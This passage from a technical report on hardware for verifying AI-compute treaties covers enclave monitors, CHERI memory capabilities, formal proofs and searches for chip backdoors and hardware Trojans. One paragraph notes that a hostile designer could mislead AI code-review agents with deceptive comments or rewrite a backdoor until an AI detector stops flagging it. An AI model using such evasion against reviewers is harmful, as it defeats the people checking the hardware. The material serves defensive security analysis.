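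3. The monitor takes a hash of each enclave while the operating system loads it. The monitor's private key then signs a report that contains this hash and a message from the enclave.

A special signing enclave computes the last signature, and the monitor gives it the key only after checking the enclave's hash. The monitor does not compute the signature itself because it shares the cache with the operating system, which might be able to infer the key from the pattern of memory accesses. As with OpenTitan, the chain of signatures begins with the manufacturer.

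Costan and colleagues measured Sanctum's slowdown by running eleven standard test programs on one core of a simulated four-core RISC-V processor, with the other cores idle. When the enclave had a quarter of the shared cache, most programs took less than 3% longer than on an ordinary processor. Two programs that depend on a large cache took about 11% and 13% longer. With an eighth of the cache, the worst-affected program lost 23% of its performance. Nearly all of the slowdown came from having less cache. A program that reads once through a file of model weights would probably slow down only a little, because it rarely reuses data.

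Sanctum also needs little extra hardware. Costan and colleagues estimate 500 extra logic gates per core, an increase of 0.78%, but the parts they list add up to 1,450, which would be about 2.3%. Neither the extra gates nor the new checks reduce the processor's clock speed.

### What the proofs cover

Sanctorum is a later version of the monitor, by a team from MIT and Berkeley, that can run on other processors if they meet a short list of requirements. The version for Sanctum has 5,785 lines of code. The part that doesn't depend on the processor has only 1,011, not counting the start-up code, the hash function and the standard library. Developers can patch the monitor, which they couldn't do with a circuit, and the Verifier would see a new hash after the patch.

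A Verifier would also want evidence that the monitor isolates enclaves correctly. The strongest comes from Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*, who wrote mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They began with an idealised enclave platform and an attacker who controls the operating system, and proved that the platform has three properties:

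- Integrity: the attacker can influence an enclave only through its inputs.
- Confidentiality: if two runs differ only in the enclave's secrets, the attacker observes the same thing in both, apart from what the enclave itself outputs.
- Secure measurement: the hash in an attestation report correctly identifies the enclave's initial state.

They then built a detailed model of Sanctum and proved that each of its operations corresponds to an operation on the ideal platform, so the model has the same properties. A separate proof shows that enclaves in the model never share cache slots. The proof for SGX holds only against a weaker attacker who cannot observe the cache or the page tables. The models are about 4,800 lines long and the proofs another 4,300, and a computer checks everything in under five minutes.

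These proofs cover a model with one core running one thread, whereas Sanctum has several cores that can call the monitor at the same time. They assume that the hash function is secure and that only software can change memory. They also don't cover the monitor's code. Lebedev and colleagues write that Sanctorum follows a verified specification but "is not formally verified". A programming mistake in the monitor could therefore break the isolation even if the proofs are correct.

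Two governments could afford to close this last gap by verifying Sanctorum. Costan and colleagues mention that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years for 9,000 lines of code. At that rate, verifying all of Sanctorum would take about 13 person-years.

### Keystone on unmodified processors

Sanctum needs a modified processor. *Keystone* (Lee, Kohlbrenner and colleagues, 2020) adapts many of the same ideas to standard RISC-V processors, but its default protection is weaker.

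Keystone relies on physical memory protection (PMP), a standard RISC-V feature. A processor has up to 16 numbered PMP entries. Each one covers a range of memory and sets whether the operating system and ordinary programs may read, write or execute it. The lowest-numbered entry applies where several overlap, and the processor refuses access to any address that no entry covers. Only machine-mode software can change the entries.

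1. At start-up, the monitor sets the first entry to block access to its own memory and the last entry to allow access to everything. The first entry has priority, so the operating system can use all memory except the monitor's.
2. To create an enclave, the operating system picks an unbroken block of memory. The monitor checks that the block doesn't overlap another enclave, then gives it an entry that blocks all access. Every core receives this entry.
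3. When a core enters the enclave, the monitor opens the enclave's entry on that core and narrows the last entry to a small buffer shared with the operating system. The enclave can now access only its own memory and the buffer.
4. When the core leaves the enclave, the monitor reverses both changes. When the operating system destroys the enclave, the monitor first erases its memory.

The monitor always needs two PMP entries, so a processor with 16 entries can support 14 enclaves. PMP also restricts only the processor's cores, not other devices, which is a more serious limit for verification. AI accelerators read and write main memory directly, so a Keystone server would need something like Sanctum's filter to keep them out of an enclave's memory.

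Each enclave contains an application and its own runtime, a very small operating system. The monitor handles isolation and attestation, while the runtime manages the enclave's page tables and passes requests to the outside. This arrangement hides missing pages from the main operating system without Sanctum's extra circuits. Lee and colleagues wrote their own runtime, Eyrie, and also adapted seL4 to work as a runtime by changing 290 lines.

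Keystone's own part of the monitor is about 1,600 lines of code. Cryptography, start-up code and support for a particular chip bring the machine-mode software to 10,700 lines, and Eyrie adds 1,800 to 3,600. The trusted software around an application therefore totals 12,000 to 15,000 lines, which a Verifier's engineers could read in full.

Lee and colleagues tested Keystone on the FU540, a RISC-V chip from SiFive. Programs that mostly compute ran within 1% of their normal speed. Writing files was 36% slower and reading them was 41% slower, because all the data has to pass through the shared buffer. Nine image-recognition networks ran between 3% faster and 7% slower than outside an enclave. The largest had 36.5 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and ran on the processor with no AI accelerator.

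Start-up takes longer because the monitor needs about two million clock cycles to check and hash each page of an enclave. On this one-gigahertz chip, a 140 MB program takes more than a minute to load. Lee and colleagues attribute the delay to unoptimised hashing code. Keystone also could not run one enclave on several cores at once.

### Optional protections and their price

Keystone's stronger protections are optional because its designers expected different users to face different attackers. On the FU540, the monitor can reserve half of the shared cache for an enclave while the enclave runs. It can also give the enclave up to 2 MB of on-chip memory. If the enclave needs more, its runtime moves pages out to main memory and can encrypt them first. The table gives the slowdown for five test programs with 1 MB of on-chip memory.

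| Test program | Reserved cache | On-chip memory | On-chip memory with encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing (SHA-512) | 0.3% | None | None |
| Large-number arithmetic | 1.6% | 0.4% | 12% |
| File compression | 129% | 80% | 616% |
| Encryption (AES) | 66% | 1,471% | 4,553% |
| Sorting | None | 12,446% | 26,832% |

The hashing program fits entirely in on-chip memory, so protecting it against somebody who taps the main memory doesn't slow it down. The sorting program doesn't fit, and takes about 270 times as long with this protection. A program that searches for prime numbers had not finished after ten hours. A treaty program that only adds up operation counts and signs a total might fit in one or two megabytes. A program that has to examine model weights wouldn't fit, and would be too slow to be useful. Dedicated encryption hardware would help a great deal, but according to Keystone's README,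 the project doesn't provide any because it would require a proprietary memory controller.

### Which attackers each design excludes

| Attack | Sanctum | Keystone, default | Keystone with FU540 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious operating system | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Observing the shared cache | Protected | No protection | Protected |
| Reading or changing data on the memory bus | Excluded | No protection | Encryption works; protection against changes is incomplete |
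| Observing which addresses cross the memory bus | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Faults in the hardware | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Speculative execution | Defences planned in 2018 | No protection | No protection |

Both designs assume that the processor works correctly. Sanctum explicitly excludes rowhammer attacks, in which software accesses memory in a pattern that flips nearby bits. Keystone's threat model covers attackers who interfere with signals outside the chip's package but not inside it, so it excludes attacks that use lasers or voltage pulses. Earl Grey has a duplicate processor core to catch such attacks, but neither Sanctum nor Keystone has an equivalent.

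In speculative execution, a fast processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early. Wrong guesses are discarded but can still leave traces of secret data in the cache. In a 2019 preprint, Lee and colleagues advised users to avoid out-of-order cores, which reorder instructions to save time. Nearly all modern server processors have such cores, so following the advice would restrict a verification program to slower chips.

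The memory bus, which carries data between the processor and the separate main memory chips, matters most for a treaty because the Prover has the whole machine in its own building. Sanctum guards against an owner who starts a modified monitor, since the certificate will then have a different hash. But it has no defence against an owner who reads or changes memory directly.

The Prover could change the program's result or steal the attestation key to forge reports. The Prover reading the weights is usually not a concern, because they already belong to the Prover. An enclave's hash covers only its initial state, so it would not reveal a later change in memory. Sanctum also keeps the monitor's attestation key in main memory while the machine runs. Lee and colleagues propose running Keystone's monitor entirely from on-chip memory, where it would take up less than 150 KB. This would require a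 change to the start-up code, which they describe but did not build.

Since 2025, university researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server's memory bus can defeat enclaves from Intel and AMD, and some recovered attestation keys. Those processors encrypt the enclave's memory, but Sanctum and the default version of Keystone do not, so they would be easier targets for the same attacker. Publishing the design doesn't prevent this, because anyone who holds the machine can get at the data that leaves the chip.

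Adding encryption would not be enough either, since it was not enough for the commercial products. A stronger design would also detect data that somebody has altered or replaced with an older copy. It would need oblivious memory to hide which addresses the program uses. Oblivious memory disguises the real accesses among many others and slows the machine considerably. The alternatives are to keep everything secret inside the chip, which suits only small programs, or to put the processor and its memory in a protective enclosure.

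In December 2025 the Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), a Linux Foundation group that promotes enclaves and similar technology, reported that it had discussed recent publications assessing the field. It acknowledged that its documents may not reflect the responsibility that remains with the cloud provider. In a treaty, the Prover takes the cloud provider's place, and the Verifier cannot leave any responsibility with the Prover.

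### What is still in use, and what replaced it

Neither project produced a complete open chip. Sanctum's design is public down to the circuits, but its performance results come from simulation and no one appears to have manufactured it. Keystone has run on manufactured chips, but the FU540's design is closed. Lee and colleagues also had to simulate the root of trust and the source of random numbers. According to Keystone's README, nobody has designed or made a hardware root of trust for it, and the developers invite anyone with an open-source one to get in touch. OpenTitan would be an obvious candidate, though someone would still have to connect it to Keystone and have the result manufactured.

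Keystone found users. Its website lists seven academic papers and a prototype that an engineer from the disk maker Seagate presented in 2020. The project later joined the Confidential Computing Consortium and tried to make its code ready for production, but it seems not to have succeeded. Keystone's *Getting Started* describes the software as "not formally verified, nor matured" and recommends it for research only. By mid-2026 the consortium had voted to give Keystone emeritus status, which means it is no longer an active project there, although others can revive it. A state that adopted Keystone today would have to maintain the code itself.

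Newer RISC-V standards keep much of this approach. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specification* for "supervisor domains" describes how to divide both memory and devices among several isolated systems on one processor. This addresses the gap in PMP that would be a problem for a server with AI accelerators. The design stores permissions in a table that can cover many small areas of memory, so a handful of registers no longer limits the number of enclaves. RISC-V International's *Implementing Application Processor TEEs using RISC-V Supervisor Domains* (2025) presents supervisor domains as a basis for anything from a simple split between secure and ordinary software to confidential computing in the cloud.

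A related standard, the Confidential VM Extension (CoVE), protects whole virtual machines. Ortiz's slides, *RISC-V Confidential Computing*, show a trusted machine-mode program that switches the processor between domains, much as the monitors of Sanctum and Keystone switch between enclaves. Sahita and Patra (2024), in *Updates on RISC-V Confidential Computing*, credit the first prototype of supervisor domains to Gregor Haas, whom Keystone's README also lists as a contributor. Protecting a whole virtual machine makes it easier to move existing software, but adds the operating system inside it to the trusted computing base. Keystone's minimal runtime is a better fit for a small program that two rival states have to audit line by line.

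The standards are also less settled than the older research code. CoVE's specifications are not ratified, according to RISC-V International's public repository, *RISC-V AP-TEE TG Specifications*. Sahita and Patra's prototype ran in an emulator. *ACE* (2025) describes an open-source system for embedded RISC-V devices. The system can run on off-the-shelf processors and influenced CoVE. Another open effort brings OP-TEE, an established operating system for secure environments, to RISC-V. The RISE Project's *Project Plan* gives a start date of July 2026 and estimates that the first part will arrive in mid-November.

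## CHERI, processors that limit what each pointer can reach

An enclave protects a program from other software, but not from the program's own errors. A treaty's counting program must read data that the Prover supplies, and one programming error could let the Prover change the total or copy the signing key. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is an extension to a processor's instruction set that stops a large class of these errors. It also lets engineers divide a program into parts that don't have to trust each other.

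### One write past the end

In C and C++, the languages of most low-level software, a pointer holds the address of some data but not its length. Suppose a counting program reserves 16 bytes, at addresses 1000 to 1015, for the name of a training run, and stores the treaty's limit on operations at address 1016. The Prover sends a 24-byte name. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the program keeps copying past address 1015, and the last eight bytes of the name overwrite the limit. The device may then sign "below the limit" for any total.

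On a CHERI processor, the program reaches the 16 bytes through a capability, a pointer that carries bounds and permissions. The processor checks the bounds and permissions at every access. The seventeenth byte would go to address 1016, which is out of bounds, so the processor stops the instruction before it changes anything and runs error-handling code. The compiler sets most of these bounds, so engineers can often recompile existing C code with few changes.

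Schreyer (2026), in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, traces errors of this kind from the Morris worm of 1988 to the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, which exposed the memory of a widely used cryptographic library. Newer languages such as Rust prevent many of them, but existing software has to be rewritten to benefit. Rust is also a weaker defence against a malicious programmer. Amar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHERIoT RTOS*, point out that malicious code can exploit known flaws in the Rust compiler to get around the language's safety rules.

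### Inside a capability

CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small 32-bit processors, fits each pointer into 64 bits and a tag. Amar, Chisnall and colleagues (2023) describe the format in *CHERIoT*.

| Field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 32 | Where the pointer currently points |
| Base and top | 9 each | The ends of the permitted range, in shortened form |
| Exponent | 4 | The scale of the base and top |
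| Permissions | 6 | Whether the holder may read, write, execute and so on |
| Object type | 3 | Whether the capability is sealed, and with which type |
| Reserved | 1 | Unused |
| Tag | 1, held separately | Whether the capability is valid |

The processor stores only nine bits of each bound and takes the upper bits from the address, because two full 32-bit bounds would double the size of the capability. In the example, the address 1000 equals 512 + 488, so the base field is 488 and the top field is 504. The processor adds 512 to each and gets a base of 1000 and a top of 1016, the first address past the end. It applies a small correction when a range crosses a multiple of 512. Objects of up to 511 bytes get exact bounds. The bounds of larger objects must be multiples of a power of two, which wastes about 0.2% of memory on average.

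The tag makes a capability impossible to forge. Software can't address the tag directly, and the processor clears it whenever a program writes ordinary data over any part of the capability. An attacker who writes the right 64 bits into memory therefore gets only a number that the processor won't use as a pointer.

A program can make a new capability only from a valid one it already holds, and the new one can't have wider bounds or more permissions than the original. Engineers call this rule monotonicity. When a CHERIoT processor starts, it holds three "root" capabilities, which cover writable memory, executable memory and sealing. The start-up code derives narrower capabilities from them and then erases the roots.

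### Sealing and compartments

The holder of a sealed capability can store it or pass it on, but can't use or change it. Unsealing it requires another capability with authority over the same object type. One kind of sealed capability points to a function and is unsealed only when the program jumps to it, so the holder can call the function but can't read the data behind it.

CHERIoT's operating system uses sealing to divide firmware into compartments, each with its own code, private data and import table. At start-up, this table contains the only capabilities that may lead outside the compartment. To call a function in another compartment, a program passes a sealed capability from the table to the switcher, a routine of about 355 instructions. The switcher unseals the capability, clears any registers and stack memory that could leak data, and jumps to the function. It clears them again when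 the function returns. An empty call between compartments takes about 209 clock cycles, or less than a microsecond at 250 megahertz, compared with six cycles for an ordinary function call.

The trusted software consists of the switcher, a loader that sets up the compartments, the memory allocator and the scheduler. It contains about 6,600 lines of C++, plus the switcher's instructions. That is roughly half the size of the trusted software around a Keystone application, although Keystone's total includes cryptography and attestation. The trusted parts also have limited rights. For example, the scheduler could refuse to run a program but couldn't read the program's data.

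### From Cambridge to a microcontroller

The University of Cambridge and SRI International, an American research institute, began work on CHERI around 2010. According to *CHERIoT* (Chisnall, 2025), the project grew out of a difficulty with Capsicum, an earlier system for isolating parts of a program. Capsicum worked well for new software, but isolating an existing library meant running it as a separate process and turning every shared data structure into a message. CHERI makes it safe to share data with the library by passing a pointer, as an ordinary function call does.

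In January 2022, Arm released Morello, a prototype CHERI processor that can run a full operating system. Its capabilities are 128 bits long, twice the length of an ordinary pointer, plus a tag. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) tested Morello and concluded that the added length halves the effective cache size for programs that use many pointers.

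Microsoft researchers in Cambridge then adapted CHERI to microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers inside everyday devices. They built CHERIoT-Ibex from Ibex, the open processor core that OpenTitan also uses. Microsoft later handed the specification and the operating system to an independent project, the CHERIoT Platform, under a legal agreement that both will stay open source. Microsoft still controls the core, which is also open. Two states could therefore each keep a full copy of the design and continue the work without Microsoft.

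### Memory that a program has given back

Bounds alone don't prevent a second common error, use after free. Suppose the parser in a verification device frees a block of memory, and the allocator then gives the same block to the signing component for a temporary secret. If the parser has kept its old pointer, its bounds still cover the block, and the parser can read the secret.

CHERIoT assigns a revocation bit to every eight bytes of the memory that programs allocate and free, and protects that memory in three steps.

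1. When a program frees an object, the allocator sets the object's revocation bits and erases its contents.
2. Whenever the processor loads a capability from memory, it looks up the revocation bit for the capability's lower bound. If the bit is set, the processor clears the tag. Narrowing the old pointer beforehand doesn't help, because its lower bound always stays inside the original object.
3. A background circuit goes through the whole memory and clears the tags of any remaining old pointers. The allocator reuses the block only after a complete pass.

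A pass over one mebibyte of memory takes about 1.5 milliseconds on a 250-megahertz chip. The method suits small chips because they have little memory to search. Protection for larger CHERI processors is still a research topic, and *FRESCO* (2026) is a recent proposal.

### A report on who can call what

The import tables also help an auditor. The linker, the program that joins the compiled compartments into one firmware image, writes a machine-readable report. According to *CHERIoT Programmers' Guide* (Chisnall), the report contains hashes of each compartment's code and lists every way the compartment can interact with anything outside its private memory. The slides *CHERIoT Audit* (Chisnall, 2025) show one device's entry, which allows the compartment to read and write 4,096 bytes of the device's registers but not to store capabilities there.

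The auditor writes rules and a program checks the report against them. One rule from Amar, Chen and colleagues requires that exactly one compartment can call the network:

count(data.compartment.compartments_calling("NetAPI")) == 1

The auditor doesn't need the source code of every compartment for this. Amar, Chen and colleagues mention a situation similar to a treaty, in which two organisations supply code for one device and each signs the firmware only if the report satisfies its own policy.

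They also consider the backdoor that a malicious maintainer hid in liblzma, a data-compression library, to attack the remote-login program OpenSSH. On CHERIoT, the library would typically have its own compartment, with no access to the encryption code's memory. The report would show if a new version began to use the network, but not if the library misused rights it already had.

### A parser and a signer from rival states

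Consider firmware that reads an AI chip's activity records and signs a statement that a training run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Prover writes the parser, because it knows the format of the records. The Verifier writes the signer. They agree on four rules:

- Only the parser can read the port where the records arrive.
- Only the signer can use the signing key or access the limit.
- The parser can call one function of the signer, which accepts a single number, the total.
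- Only the signer can use the outgoing connection.

The first rule protects the Prover, since the Verifier's code never receives the records, and the second protects the Verifier. Each side builds the firmware, checks the report and signs the image. The device's secure boot must then require both signatures.

Suppose the Prover's parser has the 16-byte error described earlier. An overlong name now causes a trap inside the parser, and the limit and the key stay unchanged. The parser's error handler can restart only that compartment. When Amar, Chen and colleagues deliberately crashed the network software in a test device, the software restarted in 0.27 seconds.

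A hostile parser is harder to contain, but CHERIoT's designers assume that an attacker can run any instructions inside a compartment. The Verifier therefore doesn't need to trust the Prover's compiler either.

| What the hostile parser tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the key at a guessed address | The processor stops it, because a plain number is not a capability |
| Build a capability out of bytes | The result has no tag |
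| Widen the bounds of a capability it holds | The result is invalid |
| Read what the signer left on the stack | The switcher has already cleared it |
| Send the records over the network | The parser has no capability to call the network |
| Crash again and again | Reports may stop, and CHERI cannot prevent this |
| Give a total of 10²⁴ when the true total is 10²⁶ | The signer signs a false statement |

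The last attempt succeeds because the parser breaks no memory rule. The Verifier would still have to read the parser's source code, compile it and compare the binary's hash with the one in the report.

Alternatively, each state could supply a parser, and the signer could sign only if the two totals match. The second parser would need its own compartment, which takes only about 83 bytes of memory beyond its code and data. The Prover would worry about giving its records to the Verifier's parser, but it could check in the build report that this parser can pass data only to the signer. The parser might still leak a little information through timing or through the number it reports. Neither parser would help if the AI chip sent incomplete records.

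### What the protection costs

Amar, Chisnall and colleagues measured several versions of Ibex for a 28-nanometre process. The natural comparison for CHERI is PMP, the standard RISC-V memory protection that Keystone relies on. CoreMark is a common speed test for small processors.

| Version of Ibex | Logic gates | Estimated power | CoreMark score per MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory protection | 26,988 | 1.44 mW | 2.086 |
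| 16-entry PMP | 55,905 | 2.16 mW | Not reported |
| Capabilities | 58,110 | 2.58 mW | 1.811 |
| Capabilities and revocation check | 58,431 | 2.58 mW | 1.624 |
| The same with background circuit | 61,422 | 2.73 mW | Not reported |

The full version has about 10% more gates than the one with PMP, but the core is only a small part of a chip. lowRISC estimates that CHERIoT would add 1% to the area of a complete Earl Grey chip, while PMP adds 0.6%.

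The loss of speed is larger, at more than 20% with the revocation check. Much of it comes from Ibex's narrow connection to memory, because loading one capability takes two transfers. On Flute, a larger core with a wider connection, the loss was only about 6%. Two known compiler bugs worsened both results. For a program that adds up counts and signs a total every few seconds, a 20% loss would hardly matter.

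### How many attacks it would stop

*Project Sunburst* (Ferris and Povey, 2025) quotes Microsoft's figure that 70% of the vulnerabilities it reports each year are memory-safety errors. Schreyer quotes a Google estimate of about 75% for the flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Neither figure measures the share that CHERI would stop. An earlier analysis of CHERI on Unix-like systems found gaps in its protection against use after free, and CHERIoT's designers tried to close them. CHERI also turns an error into a crash, so an attacker may still be able to interrupt a service. It does not prevent logic errors, such as a wrong formula for counting operations, although a compartment can limit the damage.

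### Proofs about the core

CHERI's limits on pointers hold only if the circuit implements them correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proves that the processor's RTL and the official executable specification produce the same sequence of memory reads and writes, for programs of any length, if they start in the same state. This goes further than the proofs for Sanctum, which covered only a model of the design.

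The work uncovered about 30 bugs, nearly all in the new capability features. Four broke monotonicity. One of these was in the instruction that narrows a capability's bounds. It checked that the new upper bound was not too high but did not check the lower bound, so a program might have gained access to memory below its permitted range. When the paper appeared, the designers had fixed or were still discussing most of the bugs. The core was at an early stage, and some bugs would probably have come up in ordinary testing, but others appeared only when several instructions interacted in an unusual way.

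The proof leaves out multiplication and division, some control registers and debug mode. A Prover with the device in its own building might well try the debug connection. The proof also doesn't cover timing. *VeriCHERI* (2024), a separate check of the same core, found that an attacker could in principle learn a little about any word in memory from how long instructions take. Both teams used commercial verification software, so a state repeating the proofs would have to trust a closed tool or adapt the proofs to an open one.

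### Chips and standards

Version 1.0 of the CHERIoT specification came out in November 2025, with an instruction set that had not changed since December 2024. CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0 Released!* promises support for years to come.

SCI Semiconductor, a British startup, makes the first commercial CHERI chips, called ICENI. In April 2025 it planned to have test chips by the end of that year and large volumes in early 2026. The first chips came back from the foundry in March 2026, according to a CHERIoT Platform announcement by a co-founder of SCI. They contain CHERIoT-Ibex and run at up to 250 megahertz, a little below the target of 300. In September, *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (Today's Startup News, 2026) reported that the company had raised money to scale up production. A November trade article by Hackett (2026), in *SCI Semiconductor*, still described the range as in development.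 A state could probably get chips for a prototype, but it is unclear whether it could buy thousands.

ICENI draws on Sunburst, an open chip design from lowRISC that combines CHERIoT-Ibex with circuits from OpenTitan. A faster open core, Kudu, can start two instructions at once and has a longer pipeline than Ibex. *CHERIoT-Kudu* (Chisnall, 2026) presents it as the high-performance option, with a larger area.

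The wider RISC-V standard is late. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* aimed for approval in August 2025, but its *RISC-V Tech Journal* shows reviewers still discussing how to organise and name the extension that October, and records no approval up to March 2026. CHERIoT 2.0 will build on this standard, so a treaty device designed now would use version 1.0 or wait for 2.0.

### Keys, faults and the physical chip

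CHERI controls access to a key in memory, but it doesn't generate the key, certify it or sign attestation reports. A verification device would need a root of trust to do these jobs. lowRISC has designed a development board, Sonata XL, that connects a CHERIoT system to a separate Earl Grey chip. Putting CHERIoT-Ibex inside Earl Grey would take little extra area, but it would require manufacturing a new chip, and the wait could be as long as OpenTitan's.

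Physical attacks are also outside CHERI's threat model. Schreyer simulated them on an emulated 64-bit CHERI processor by flipping bits in capabilities or skipping a check. One or two precise faults were enough for each of four kinds of attack, including a buffer overflow and a use after free. A real attacker might need many attempts to hit the right bit at the right moment, so these counts are a minimum. CHERI made the attacks harder, since none worked without a fault. Schreyer recommends error-correcting memory for capabilities and repeating the most important checks. Earl Grey's duplicate processor core serves a similar purpose, but it would not detect a flipped tag in memory that both cores read.

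The proofs cover the RTL and the linker's report covers the software, but neither covers the finished silicon. A hardware Trojan that set a tag in response to a secret signal could give an attacker access to every compartment on the chip, and the report would still pass the audit.

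## Checking a design for backdoors and a finished chip against its design

A designer can hide a backdoor in a chip's published source code, and a foundry can add one during manufacturing even if that code is clean. Finding them takes two separate checks, because a chip can pass either one and fail the other. Reviewers search the source code (RTL) for anything the designer may have hidden, and a laboratory compares the finished silicon with the design.

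### Searching the source code

A backdoor in RTL can look like a mistake. A designer who deliberately leaves out a check on who may read a key register creates the same hole as an engineer who forgets it, and can call it an accident if somebody notices. Reviewers therefore have to look for every exploitable flaw, deliberate or not.

Public contests give some idea of how well this works. Since 2018, the organisers of Hack@DAC have hidden flaws in a chip design and given contestants all of its RTL. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe searching altered versions of OpenTitan in three contests in 2024 and 2025. They combined simulation, formal proofs, automatic code checks, AI models and fuzzing, which feeds a design large numbers of varied inputs. No method was enough alone, because each exposed different kinds of flaw. Contest results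 may also be too encouraging, because a treaty's reviewers would have no clean original to compare with the design they were checking. MacDonald and colleagues cite research in which AI models found planted flaws by making that comparison.

In *SecRTL-Bench*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI models on 413 planted flaws in open designs, including 59 in parts of OpenTitan. They used simulation to confirm that each flaw broke a security rule. The best model scored 59.83 out of 100 on a combined measure of detecting, locating and repairing flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest detection rate, 91%, but scored only 5 out of 100 for pointing to the right lines. Gemini 4 Argon had a detection rate of 74% and scored 51 for location. The OpenTitan cases average 15,000 lines of code, so a reviewer can do little with a warning that doesn't locate the flaw. The detection test also included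 270 designs with no planted flaw, and if the rate counts correct answers across both groups, a model that called every design flawed would score about 60%.

These models looked for flaws that somebody had planted but had not tried very hard to disguise. MacDonald and colleagues tested their AI agents, Mjolnir, on accidental flaws. They scanned a release of Caliptra's core firmware that contained 34 known security flaws, which the developers later fixed. Mjolnir found 10 of them with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. With Flash, Mjolnir initially noticed 18, but its reviewing agents wrongly dismissed eight. A state with enough staff could have people examine the dismissed findings too.

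A hostile designer would make the search harder. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code doesn't try to manipulate the agents, for example through misleading comments. Each agent begins with a single file, so a designer could spread a backdoor across several. *TrojanLoC* (2025) describes an AI tool that marks suspicious lines in RTL and was built on more than 17,000 designs covering four families of malicious circuit. A designer could run the same tool on a backdoor and rewrite the backdoor until the tool stopped marking it.

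Formal proofs are harder to evade because they cover every possible input, including the one secret value that might trigger a backdoor. The proof for CHERIoT-Ibex would have failed if the core made an extra memory access in response to such a value. But it covers only one core. A root of trust has many other blocks, and each would need its own exact specification.

Cash rewards bring in more reviewers. Flashbots suggests raising a bounty slowly until someone claims it, and using the amount claimed to estimate the cost of an attack. In one version, the organisers load a key that controls some cryptocurrency into any device that passes attestation. Whoever extracts the key keeps the money, so nobody has to judge the claim. An unclaimed bounty is good evidence that the device is secure against ordinary criminals, but weaker evidence that it is secure against a state, which might value a working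 backdoor far more than the prize.

### Whether publication helps attackers

Secrecy slows attackers down. In an earlier post on bunniestudios, Huang accepts that secrecy makes sense when even a short delay can save lives, when the owner controls who gets the hardware, and when losing a secret is better than revealing it. Military equipment meets these conditions, but bank cards do not, because banks hand them out to potential attackers.

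A treaty device resembles the bank card. The Prover is a possible attacker, and it will not install the device unless it can read the design. The states could still share the RTL only with each other, which would keep it from criminals and third countries but also from the outside researchers who have found flaws in OpenTitan. MacDonald and colleagues argue that attackers can already use general-purpose AI models to write exploits, so tools like theirs mostly help the code's maintainers.

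Whether publishing the design helps defenders more than attackers depends on timing. A flaw in the RTL can be fixed if someone reports it before manufacture, but afterwards it is permanent, and only an attacker gains much from finding it. OpenTitan took almost three years to go from frozen RTL to a product, and a device might stay in service for many more. Attackers would be searching with AI models that did not exist when the reviewers finished. Two states would therefore do best to publish early, pay for a long search before they order masks, and budget for a second version of the chip. Searching for flaws during development is already practical. Three root-of-trust projects run Mjolnir on proposed code changes, and it checked more than 800 of them in four months.

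### What a hardware Trojan changes

Even if the RTL is clean, a hardware Trojan can alter any part of the layout made from it. The layout consists mostly of rows of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as a single logic gate. Filler cells with no logic occupy the gaps, and several layers of metal wiring run above the cells.

| Trojan | Change to the chip | What could reveal it |
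|---|---|---|
| Added cells | Logic in place of filler | Electron microscope images of the cell layer |
| Replaced cells | One gate exchanged for another of the same width | The same images, unless the two gates look alike |
| Changed wiring | Connections moved, added or cut | Images of the metal layers |
| Changed doping | Different chemical treatment of a transistor with the same shape | Special microscope techniques, at high cost |
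| Extra memory | More rows or whole blocks | Infrared for blocks, an electron microscope for rows |
| Exchanged chip | A different chip in the same package | Most images of the silicon |

Some Trojans are always active and may show up in an ordinary test. A triggered Trojan activates only on a rare event, such as a particular number on an internal connection, and needs extra circuitry to recognise that event. According to Flashbots, comparing a 64-bit value with a fixed number takes more than 100 gates, or over 400 transistors.

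A backdoor's effects range from leaking a key to disabling the chip or making it wear out early. In a treaty, the Verifier would worry most about a circuit that falsifies counts or weakens the random numbers used to generate a key. The Prover would worry about leaks and a hidden off switch.

Designers can try to leave attackers no room to add cells. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process, while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses that the experts could exploit.

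### Delayering and the 2023 test

The most thorough inspection is delayering followed by circuit extraction. An electron microscope photographs every layer, then software joins the pictures, identifies the cells and traces the wires between them. Reviewers can compare the resulting netlist with one derived from the published RTL. The method doesn't require an official layout, but it is slow, and tracing the metal layers automatically is still a research problem.

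If the foundry or designer provides the layout, the laboratory can compare pictures of the chip with it directly. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this on four real chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They milled and etched each chip from the back to expose its lowest layer, which contains the cells, so they didn't have to strip the wiring.

A red team had altered the layout files, so each chip differed from its file in ten randomly chosen places. In each file, four changes represented added cells and six represented replaced ones. A blue team had to find these 40 differences among 3.4 million cells. To find added cells, its software looked for vias, the small vertical metal contacts that show up as bright dots, in places where the layout had only filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell's picture with a reference picture of the same cell type.

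| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

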